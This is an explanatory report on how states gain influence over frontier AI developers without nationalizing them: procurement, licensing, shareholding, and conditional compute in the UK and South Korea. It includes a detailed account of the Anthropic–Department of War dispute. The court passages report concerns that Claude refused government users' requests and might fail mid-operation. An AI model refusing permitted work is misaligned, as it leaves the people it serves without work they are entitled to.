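# Public–private arrangements for frontier AI development short of nationalization

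## Forms of state involvement between private development and nationalization

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the companies that build them. Most of these companies are private. Nationalization would transfer them, or their key assets, to state ownership and control. Under hybrid arrangements that stop short of nationalization, private firms continue to develop the models while the state holds specified powers over them. A government might buy the models, test them before release, license their developers, take shares, or keep a right to intervene in an emergency. These options give the state very different powers, and the size of its ownership stake does not reliably indicate how much control it has.

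### What developers and states need from each other

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the abilities of the most advanced models of the day, so last year's frontier models may no longer qualify. The center puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also develop frontier models, as do the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

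A developer begins by training a neural network on huge quantities of text, code and images, using many thousands of specialized chips. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, write software or carry out long tasks. The developer then tests and releases the model. The leading US developers mostly sell access to their models and keep the weights on servers they own or rent, so they can withdraw a model later. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. No one can recall those copies, so a state that wants influence over them has to act before the weights are published.

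Frontier AI development requires more physical infrastructure than most software, which leads developers to seek government help. They need advanced chips, whose export governments control. They also need land and electricity for data centers, and permits to build them and connect them to the grid. Government contracts bring revenue, and diplomats can help open foreign markets. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists most of these needs among the pressures now bringing US laboratories and the government closer together.

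Governments want several things in return. Defense and intelligence agencies want the best models inside their own secure systems. Security officials want to learn about dangerous abilities before criminals or rival states can exploit them, and to keep the weights from being stolen. Money and dependence also matter. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that no serious state wants its economy, defense and public services to rest entirely on private or foreign AI. These aims can conflict. For example, an agency that wants a powerful model quickly for its own hackers has little reason to welcome a long safety review.

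### Ownership and control

In economics, a residual control right is the right to decide whatever a contract or law does not settle in advance. For example, a lease on a flat might fix the rent, the length of the stay and the rule on pets, but not mention the wall between the kitchen and the living room. If the tenant wants to knock down the wall, the landlord decides, because the landlord owns the flat.

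A government can own part of an AI developer without controlling it. For example, it could provide a tenth of the company's capital in return for a tenth of the profits, and agree to have no say in how the company is run. A regulator can also have the power to block the release of a model without owning any of the company.

Contracts are vague in places and omit things that later turn out to matter, so someone must have the right to decide what they leave open. In the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart's theory of the firm, owning an asset means holding this residual right. A party without it has less reason to invest in the asset, since the party that holds it can demand a better deal once the money is spent. A state that took every residual right over a developer might therefore find private investors less willing to pay for the next data center, but if it took none, it would have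 to accept the developer's choice in every case the contract didn't cover.

A contract for frontier AI will leave much unspecified. A ministry ordering trucks can specify their load and range, but one paying for a model still in training cannot list its future capabilities, because nobody knows them yet, and may struggle to verify the model's quality afterwards. Anthropic and the US Department of War had a dispute of this kind in early 2026. Anthropic supported lawful national-security uses of its models except for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the department resisted these exceptions. Both sides accepted that the military would use the models, and the Cairo Review describes the dispute as one over who sets the boundaries.

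China's government can exert extensive control over a private laboratory without owning it, through model registration, data rules, procurement, the allocation of computing power and informal guidance from officials. The Cairo Review argues that these instruments reduce the government's need to seize laboratories. Seizure could also backfire, since a laboratory that lost its best researchers might fall behind even with privileged access to state computers.

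### Soft nationalization

Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, brought the term "soft nationalization" into this debate in 2024. Earlier that year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had predicted that the US government would gather frontier research into a single state project modeled on the Manhattan Project. Convergence Analysis thought this unlikely and expected the government to add controls gradually as its security worries grew, and to take full ownership only as a last resort.

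The group argued that Washington will want control of advanced AI because private American companies lead the field, the technology will affect the balance of military power, and the government puts a high priority on staying ahead. But it expected a full takeover to be slow and expensive, since several of the parent companies were worth more than a trillion dollars each and their AI laboratories were closely tied to the rest of the business. It also expected officials to worry that the country would lose its technical lead if they removed competition. The group concluded that lighter measures could meet most of the same security goals.

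Convergence Analysis sorted these instruments into thirteen sets, most of them running from mild to severe. Oversight ranges from monitoring key metrics to stationing officials permanently inside the company, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with its inspectors at reactors. Shareholding starts with a minority stake of perhaps 10 to 25 percent, followed by a golden share (which carries special powers such as a veto over named decisions), a majority stake, and outright purchase. The group presented the instruments as a forecast and did not recommend any of them.

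Some readers objected that the term covered too much, since governments sign contracts and demand reports in every industry, and that people who would accept a reporting rule might balk at something called nationalization. Convergence Analysis largely conceded the point. A more serious objection was that the legal and financial obstacles to a real takeover would stop mattering once a government became frightened enough of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Convergence Analysis answered that a government wants only certain kinds of control, and that ownership adds little once it has them. That answer works when the state can name the controls it needs in advance, but otherwise the residual rights that come with ownership matter again, and the case for ownership gets stronger.

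Events since 2024 have mostly gone the way the group expected. By mid-2026 the Cairo Review judged that soft nationalization was already under way in the United States. It described a path in which the state first gains visibility, then gains a say over permission, then draws the laboratories into classified and military work, and considers seizure only after failure or crisis. The group's forecast would be hard to get wrong, however, because almost any new government measure fits somewhere among the thirteen sets of instruments. For anyone designing an arrangement, a list of the powers it would give the state is more useful than the label "soft nationalization".

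### Six powers and nine roles

State control over a frontier developer breaks down into six powers:

- To see: to get information about models, training runs and incidents, including by testing a model before the public has it.
- To use: to run the models for the state's own purposes, such as defending government networks.
- To restrict release: to delay a model, limit who may have it, or force its withdrawal.
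- To direct development: to decide what a company builds, how fast, or under what safeguards.
- To share profits: to receive part of the money that the models earn.
- To take over: to run the company, or specified parts of it, in place of its managers.

Directing development is the least familiar of these forms in AI. A draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, illustrates it. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the bill would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models with developers, to hold companies to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. In effect, CAISI could ban fully automated AI research.

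A state acquires these powers by taking on roles. The table lists nine, four of which need explanation. A price regulator limits what a monopoly may charge. A charterer creates a private company by special law and gives it public duties. A laboratory owner owns the site and hires a contractor to staff and run it. An emergency controller has a predefined right to take over specified operations when a stated event occurs.

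The entries are judgments about the usual case, and legal drafting could create exceptions to nearly all of them. "If written in" means the role includes the power only if a contract, charter or law grants it.

| State role | See | Use | Restrict release | Direct development | Share profits | Take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Compute supplier | Partly | If written in | If written in | Partly | If written in | No |
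| Tester | Yes | For tests only | No | No | No | No |
| Licensor | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Price regulator | Accounts only | No | No | Partly | Caps them | No |
| Shareholder | Partly | No | If written in | With enough votes | Yes | With a majority |
| Charterer | If written in | If written in | If written in | Yes, in outline | If written in | If written in |
| Laboratory owner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely any to share | Yes, by replacing the contractor |
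| Emergency controller | Once triggered | Once triggered | Once triggered | Once triggered | No | Once triggered |

Some of the partial entries reflect indirect influence. A price regulator influences development by approving which investment costs a company may recover from customers. A compute supplier does so by choosing which projects get its machines, though it has little influence over a model already trained elsewhere.

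The shareholder row has an unqualified yes only for profits. Everything else depends on votes or special terms, and a government may choose to have neither. Kalash favors small stakes with capped or suspended votes, held in a fund separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake, which on Kalash's terms could give the government no say over the company's next model.

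By contrast, the US government owned no part of Anthropic in June 2026, yet the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company's Fable 5 model offline for nineteen days (Atlantic Council, *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*). The department was acting as what the table calls a licensor, although no licensing law existed. CAISI, a tester within the same department, evaluates frontier models under agreements with their developers but has no authority to restrict those models, according to the Atlantic Council.

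In practice, governments hold several roles at once, and the combination gives them more influence than the table shows. A company that sells to the military, needs export permission and hopes for a quick data center permit may agree to a request that no official has the legal power to enforce.

### Capture and accountability

Regulatory capture occurs when public oversight shifts away from the public's interests and toward those of the firm being overseen. It can happen without bribery, since officials may rely on the firm for technical knowledge or hope to work there later, and theories differ on which route matters most. Hybrid arrangements add another route because they can give the state its own interest in the firm's success. Kalash warns that a government with shares in an AI company may become less willing to investigate it, hold it liable for harm or break up its market power. A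 decision suggests capture when it serves the firm at the public's expense and the firm's influence explains it better than the evidence does. Agreement between an overseer and a firm is not enough to show capture, because the firm may be right.

Accountability means that those who hold power must explain their decisions to someone who can check the facts and impose consequences. Here, the developer must answer to the state, and the state must answer to legislators, courts and voters. Hybrids strain both relationships because each partner can blame the other. OpenAI said that it limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model in June 2026 at the government's request, but the government's review program was officially voluntary, so it is hard to say who made the decision and who should answer for it. Secrecy makes this worse. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t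 publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had told only selected companies how it would vet frontier models. It had still not published the framework by mid-October, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. A government can also abuse such powers for political ends, for example by favoring a friendly company, which is a failure of accountability even if no company has captured the government.

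### The United States in December 2026

Frontier developers in the United States remain privately owned. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for voluntary review before release and disclaims any mandatory licensing. The administration has also intervened case by case without clear rules, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), both regard the result as de facto licensing. Six companies also signed a safety accord in September, which Duball described as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They have since promised to hire external auditors by 31 December, though Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model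 safety’*, found no deadline for the auditors to finish. Congress has three serious bills before it, each of which would give the government legal power to block a dangerous model, according to Hashim and colleagues.

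## Buying AI through national-security contracts

A government can buy frontier AI without a new law, and buying gives it an early say over what the models may do. Outsiders rarely see the terms. The US Department of War's dealings with Anthropic are an exception, because a dispute in early 2026 led to lawsuits that put emails, contract terms and technical details on the public record. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts and shows in detail how such a contract works.

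### The terms of a contract

Officials first choose the legal form of the deal. An ordinary purchase follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rulebook on competition, accounting and standard clauses. Congress also lets the department sign "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside most of that rulebook and are used mainly for research and prototypes. These agreements get the department new products sooner, often from companies that would never adopt government-style accounting. They also let the developer negotiate its own terms on intellectual property and use. But both sides give up the protection of standard clauses, and outsiders lose some of the paperwork they could have used to check the deal. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was an other transaction for prototypes.

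The military got much of its access to Anthropic's Claude models through partner companies' platforms. Buying through a prime contractor gives the department a finished system and one firm to hold responsible for it, and lets the developer reach military users without building the whole system itself. But the department then received Anthropic's usage policy through another company's contract, which is a bad way for the two to discover that they disagree about the use of AI in war.

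The July 2025 agreement ran for two years and had a ceiling of $200 million. The ceiling is the most the department may spend, so officials can choose to buy very little. The developer can't count on the money, but it gains a foothold with military users and a credential that helps it sell to other agencies.

The clause on permitted uses matters most because it allocates the residual control right, which is the right to decide about uses the contract doesn't mention. The developer keeps this right if the contract lists what the customer may do, and the customer gets it if the contract lists only what the customer may not do. Anthropic's policy for the department had fewer prohibitions than its commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. A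 contract for "all lawful uses" removes those remaining prohibitions. The department can then meet unforeseen needs without asking the supplier. The developer gets an easier sale but can no longer restrict uses that the law doesn't address or covers only with outdated rules.

Selling into classified networks takes a long time. The department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work. A developer that passes the vetting faces fewer rivals, and the department gets a model that runs inside its own systems. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down in those systems.

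A deployed Claude model does not change by itself. To improve it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before the department decides whether to install it. The military gets a stable product but risks falling behind, since new models arrive every few months. A buyer could ask for the right to modify the model, but it would need the weights and probably the developer's engineers too, and few developers would hand over the weights, their most valuable asset, for a contract of this size.

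An agency's need for secrecy can conflict with a developer's need to monitor usage limits. Anthropic's commercial service can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes block it. Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers, only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not read. This arrangement suited agencies with secrets to keep and spared Anthropic from policing military operations, but it also left Anthropic with no technical means to enforce its two prohibitions.

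The last term covers how the parties separate. A government customer usually wants the right to leave at any time and working software while it moves to a replacement. A transition clause can provide for both, and can guarantee the developer payment and a fixed end date. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help with such a handover during the negotiations.

### The dispute over all lawful uses

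The negotiations began in the fall of 2025, when the department wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance of Americans that AI makes possible. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

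The department's best argument was about who makes decisions during an operation. According to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Anthropic said at a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but Michael took it as claiming a right to approve military operations. Even if the two limits are sound, calling a software company in the middle of a battle is a bad way to apply them. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed a brief for the government, argued more broadly that a supplier may decline military business but should not become embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations.

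Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept. He threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk if it refused, and said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Judge Lin later pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since invoking the act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Hegseth formally designated the company a risk on March 3. A day later, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on contract language.

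Other suppliers were more accommodating. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break. It said the agreement allowed all lawful purposes, ruled out domestic mass surveillance, and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But it also said that law and department policy already reflected the last two principles. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the reported "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater."

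OpenAI's and Anthropic's stated principles sound similar, but they would work differently if the law changed or had a gap. OpenAI's limits follow existing law and policy, so they can change when those do, and the department writes much of the policy. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even where the law permitted the use. OpenAI's approach spares the department a supplier that makes its own judgments about acceptable use, but it doesn't address Anthropic's concern that surveillance law is out of date.

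The government's leverage came from its ability to frighten Anthropic's other customers, which a developer cannot escape by giving up the government's business. The contract's $200 million ceiling, spread over two years, came to at most $100 million a year. That was less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue, which the company reported in February 2026 was running at about $14 billion a year. In court, Anthropic estimated that the full set of bans would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars," at least twenty times the contract's yearly maximum. That is a litigant's own estimate, and Judge Lin prevented the worst losses by suspending the bans on March 26. Still, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the bans, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

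### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two statutes. Both let the department exclude such a supplier from sensitive information systems, but they define the risk differently. The older law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, defines it as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines it as the risk that "any person" may do such things or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt it or deny its use.

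On August 27, Judge Lin struck down the designation under the older law. She held that Congress had aimed the law at covert sabotage, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on its contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had claimed no milder measure would work but had not shown that anyone had considered one. The department had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand, when the company could have corrected a basic error in Michael's memo, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The government no longer defended that claim, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It also admitted that Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic had no basis in statute.

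Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled the other way on the 2018 law. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), it upheld Anthropic's exclusion from the department's supply chain by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether the model would perform when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail.

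The majority judged Anthropic by what it did and did not require a bad motive. It read "manipulate" as skillfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow it, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding from the text and legislative history that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a supply chain risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, shares her concern. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

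The wording partly supports each side. Congress wrote "any person" where the older law had "adversary," and it attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests that the others need no malice. But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage, and courts usually read such catch-all phrases in light of the words before them. The majority's reading could also have the awkward result of covering ordinary software, much of which comes with a license that limits its use.

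The government's factual case was weaker than its legal one. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao called AI models a "fundamental black box" at the May hearing, but that applies to every supplier's models. The refusals that the government's lawyers kept citing in California came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over the overseas operation began when an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude, but Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. It is reasonable to worry that a model trained to refuse some requests could refuse at a terrible moment, but that is a stronger reason to test models carefully, and buy a different one if they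 fail, than to single out one developer.

The two courts also disagreed about free speech. Katsas accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy, but found that the department had acted because the company refused an essential contract term. In the passages reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it. Judge Lin used similar reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion, noting that the usage limits had also existed for years and nobody had called them a security risk until the quarrel became public. The refusal and the public quarrel came in the same few days, so the timing doesn't show which of them led to the designation. Michael's memo is better evidence, because he listed the contract terms among his reasons but also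 complained that Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." It is therefore hard to believe that speech played no part. Henderson did not address the question, since she thought the designation unlawful anyway.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*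 still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Under the two rulings, Anthropic remains shut out of the department's own contracts and subcontracts, while civilian agencies may buy from it and defense contractors may use Claude in their other work.

### Where buying goes wrong

A customer that builds its work around one model finds it hard to switch. Hegseth called Anthropic a national security risk and in the same post required it to keep serving the department for up to six months. In April, according to news reports cited by Judge Lin, the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, began deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model. The Cairo Review argues that the problem will grow, and that the state will demand assured access and the right to override the developer once frontier models become central to military operations. A contract can reduce this pressure by requiring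 a second approved model for each critical task and a common interface, so that engineers can swap the models. Regular drills would show whether the swap works. The license should also let the department keep running the installed version through a paid transition. If the developer cannot switch the model off, that license covers most of what the department needs in the short run.

Secrecy also makes usage limits hard to enforce. If the department had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic and the people under surveillance might never have known. Much of this secrecy is unnecessary. The government filed its whole record of the designation on the court's public docket, including the emails in which the two sides argued over usage terms, so it evidently saw no danger in letting people read them. Contracts should make the usage terms public and keep only the operations classified. They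 could also require the department to keep complete logs of those operations and open them to its inspector general and to congressional committees with the right clearances. Those bodies could then enforce the usage limits without revealing military operations to the supplier.

Contracts also let officials and companies decide questions that belong to Congress. Hegseth's January 9 order set a rule for the military's use of AI across all its suppliers without a vote in Congress. Anthropic's limits were no more democratic. Amodei may be right that surveillance law is out of date, but Americans did not elect him to update it, and a limit that exists only in a contract disappears when the department changes suppliers. The D.C. Circuit majority held that the president and the secretary must balance such risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).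 That reasonably answers a company that claims the decision for itself, but it leaves open what Congress should decide. Only a statute would bind every supplier and every secretary, but a useful contract clause would require the department to notify Congress before changing the terms on surveillance or autonomous weapons, and would make those terms expire after a year or two unless officials defend them again.

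Finally, a government can use its buying power to punish a supplier for its views. The warning sign is a sanction that goes beyond what the buyer needs. Letting Anthropic's contract lapse would have freed the department from the two limits, and Judge Lin stressed that it may choose any vendor it likes. The department replied that Anthropic could have come back as a subcontractor, but Michael's memo did not mention that concern, and ordinary procurement rules already restrict the use of barred subcontractors. The sanctions also affected companies outside the dispute, whose trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process.

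To limit this, a contract could make termination or non-renewal the only penalty for a disagreement over usage terms. It could also require written reasons and a chance to reply before any harsher action. Those clauses help against an official acting in anger, but a contract is a weak defense against a power Congress gave the secretary by statute. Even a supplier with a good case may wait a long time for relief. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation and did not rule on it until September, more than six months after Hegseth issued it. If the ruling stands, the surest remedy is for Congress to amend the 2018 law so that a restriction the supplier openly wrote into its contract does not count as a supply chain risk.

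## Providing computing power with conditions

A government can also gain influence over a developer by supplying something the developer needs. Few start-ups can afford to rent enough chips to train a large model. The government can offer the chips, or help with land and power for them, and set conditions in return. A company that dislikes the conditions can decline the help, so the government's influence depends on how badly the company needs it.

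### Forms of help

The simplest way for a state to provide computing power is to award time on a public supercomputer. Britain's AI Research Resource awards this time in GPU hours. A GPU hour is one hour's use of a GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI training. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists awards of up to 10,000 hours for researchers and up to 1.4 million for large scientific projects. The state keeps the chips, so it can end its help by closing an account.

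Governments can also pay for chips in private data centers. South Korea planned to start its national model competition with rented chips and later switch to its own, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korean-Style ChatGPT in the Works*. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) describes the IndiaAI Mission as a mix of subsidies, start-up funds and competitions meant to build up young companies. It also found that the US pilot for a National AI Research Resource ran mainly on donations from Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI, Anthropic and other firms. Such a program can set conditions for the researchers it serves, but it has little power over its donors.

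Federal land, fast permits and grid connections are more useful to companies that can already pay for chips. They are also hard to take back, because the state would have to shut down a working data center. President Biden's Executive Order 14141 of January 2025 offered federal sites on terms that included security measures, new clean power and national-security evaluations of the models developed there. President Trump's Executive Order 14318 revoked it six months later. The new order still offered federal land, along with faster permits, but did not repeat those terms.

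### The conditions and how officials check them

Officials can check most eligibility rules from an applicant's documents. UK government guidance reserves one route into the AI Research Resource for small and medium-sized organizations registered in the UK. It also requires every project to take place in the UK and aim to benefit the country. Officials can verify a project's location but can only guess at its benefit. South Korea runs a chip program for small companies, universities and research institutes. Its official guide, *「첨단 GPU 활용 지원 사업」 사용자 수시 모집 공모 안내서* (2026), excludes anyone who already gets chips from a similar state program. Applicants complete a checklist and sign a pledge confirming that they don't.

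Security conditions are easiest to enforce on a machine that the state or its supplier operates. Korean users access their chips only through a remote connection, and may not share or resell them. These rules protect the machine but do little to protect the trained model, which a company can copy to its own servers. To protect the model, officials would have to inspect those servers too, even after the project ends.

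South Korea's competition also includes safety testing, but gives it little weight. In the first round, a single test covering safety, mathematics, reasoning, long texts and reliability counted for 10 of the 100 points (The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026)). A model could do badly on safety and make up the points elsewhere. A state that cares about a particular danger should require models to pass a test for it, whatever they score on everything else.

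Open publication is easy to check because anyone can download the model and read its license. South Korea considered openness when it chose its teams and set each team's share of the costs. But publishing the weights makes it pointless to guard them, so a government has to choose between requiring open publication and requiring security. It should choose security for a model with dangerous abilities.

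Domestic training can mean training inside the country or training without foreign models, and South Korea requires the latter. Its teams may use open-source tools, but they must start from newly initialized weights and train them on data they secured themselves. In the first round, ten outside experts checked this by reading technical reports and training logs. Logs help because the predictions of a model trained from scratch are almost random at first, so good early predictions suggest that training started from existing weights.

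Progress reviews give recipients a reason to appear busier than they are. The Korean chip program requires a report halfway through each project and can end the agreement if the work is far behind. It also tracks how much recipients use their chips and favors heavy users when it allocates spare ones. The guide therefore bans software that drives up chip usage without doing any AI work.

Some programs charge companies for computing power or take rights over future investment in them. The Korean program charges small companies 6.4 million won a month for a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, or less than a dollar per chip-hour. Britain gives start-ups free computing time through its Sovereign AI unit, but has taken a right of first refusal on future investment in several of them (IFA Magazine's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*).

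The last condition lets the state withdraw computing power if a recipient breaches the agreement. The Korean program warns recipients who underuse their chips before taking the chips back. If it finds misuse, it cuts off access at once, keeps the fee and may bar the recipient from later programs. Withdrawal cannot undo training that has already happened. A tougher agreement could give the state a license to use the finished model, so that a company in breach does not keep all the benefits for itself.

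### How much help it takes to bind a company

Suppose a government lends a company 2,000 chips for six months. That is about 8.8 million chip-hours, worth about $17.5 million at $2 per chip-hour. A start-up that has raised $30 million would find that computing power very hard to replace. But in early 2026 Anthropic, with revenue of about $14 billion a year, took in $17.5 million roughly every 11 hours. It would be very unlikely to delay a major release, or open its internal systems to inspectors, in exchange for the loan.

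The result does not depend much on the price of chips. South Korea's science ministry values six months' use of about 1,000 chips at 40 billion won (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*). That is about $30 million, or nearly $7 per chip-hour. At that price, the loan in the example would be worth about $60 million, still less than two days of Anthropic's revenue.

The table values several programs at the same $2 rate. It includes a Korean program planned for 2027 (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*) and the European Union's proposed gigafactories. The EU already runs smaller "AI factories" around public supercomputers. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI site, forecast five gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027.

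| Help | Amount | Value at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| UK, small-company route | Up to 20,000 hours | $40,000 |
| UK, Sovereign AI start-ups | Up to 1 million hours | $2 million |
| UK, large science projects | Up to 1.4 million hours | $2.8 million |
| South Korea, competition's third round | About 1,000 chips for six months | $8.8 million |
| Worked example | 2,000 chips for six months | $17.5 million |
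| South Korea, planned frontier program | All 10,000 chips for six months | $88 million |
| EU, one planned gigafactory | All 100,000 chips for six months | $876 million |

Only the arrangement in the last row would matter much to a leading developer, and a gigafactory is unlikely to serve a single company. The British awards are small, but the companies that want them have few alternatives. In its first three months, the Sovereign AI unit received over 200 applications for more than 67 million hours of computing time, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). With so many applicants, the unit can drop a company that breaks the rules and still have others to support. It has since closed the round.

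The value of the remaining help also falls as the company uses it. Five months into the six-month example, the government can threaten to withhold only about $3 million of computing power. It should therefore schedule the most expensive obligations early or hold back a large final installment.

A rich company can rent chips elsewhere, but it may have no way to power a new site without a grid connection. A leading developer might therefore accept conditions to get a connection, even if it would not accept them to get free chips. But the state has to set those conditions before it connects the site, and the law might not let a grid or permitting authority require model tests.

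### South Korea's elimination rounds

South Korea's competition is the best test so far of whether a state will enforce such conditions. Its goal was to produce models that perform at least 95 percent as well as the leading global models. The science ministry chose five teams in August 2025 and planned to drop one every six months (Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*).

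In January 2026 the ministry dropped two teams, NC AI and Naver Cloud, which is part of one of the country's largest technology groups. It disqualified Naver Cloud for using an encoder from Alibaba's Qwen model without resetting the weights. An encoder turns images or sound into numbers that the rest of the model can process. Asia Business Daily reported that Naver said it had its own encoder and had made little use of Alibaba's, but the ministry disregarded this reply because it came after the evaluation had begun. Evaluators also raised issues with Upstage's model, but Upstage advanced.

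The ministry enforced its rule against a powerful company, but neither side lost much. Naver Cloud was renting chips to the project and not yet receiving any, so it had none to return. The ministry then let any team apply for a replacement place, including the teams it had just removed. Naver Cloud and NC AI were not interested, and many in the industry thought the benefits were too small to justify the risk of losing again (Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026)). In September, a consortium led by Naver Cloud won another state project, to build a cybersecurity model (The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026)).

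The start-up Motif Technologies took the free place, received 768 chips, and was eliminated in August. Its model had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent benchmark, while the three surviving teams' models scored between 31 and 37. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif asked to see its detailed scores and to know whether users had tested the models blind. The ministry published only the highest and average scores in each category. It said it was protecting the companies from harm and had agreed on the criteria with them.

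A government can reasonably want a model that people find easy to use, and the ministry gave benchmarks only 40 of the 100 points. The first and last teams were 4 points apart on benchmarks, 2.4 on expert reviews and 5 on user tests. These margins were so narrow that the scoring formula could determine who was eliminated, and outsiders could not check the result. The ministry rejected Motif's objection in September and put off explaining why.

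The 95 percent target has had no such consequences. In November a ministry official put South Korea's best model at 47 on the same index, against 63 for the United States and 60 for China (안 (2026), in *엄열 과기정통부 실장 "AI 선도국 따라잡을 마지막 골든타임"*). Index points are not percentages of ability, but a 16-point gap is hard to reconcile with the target. Motif also scored 47 before the ministry cut it. A contest that only ranks teams against each other will produce winners however far behind they all are. The ministry still plans to pick two finalists in February 2027 and keep supporting them.

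### When the state needs its chosen companies to succeed

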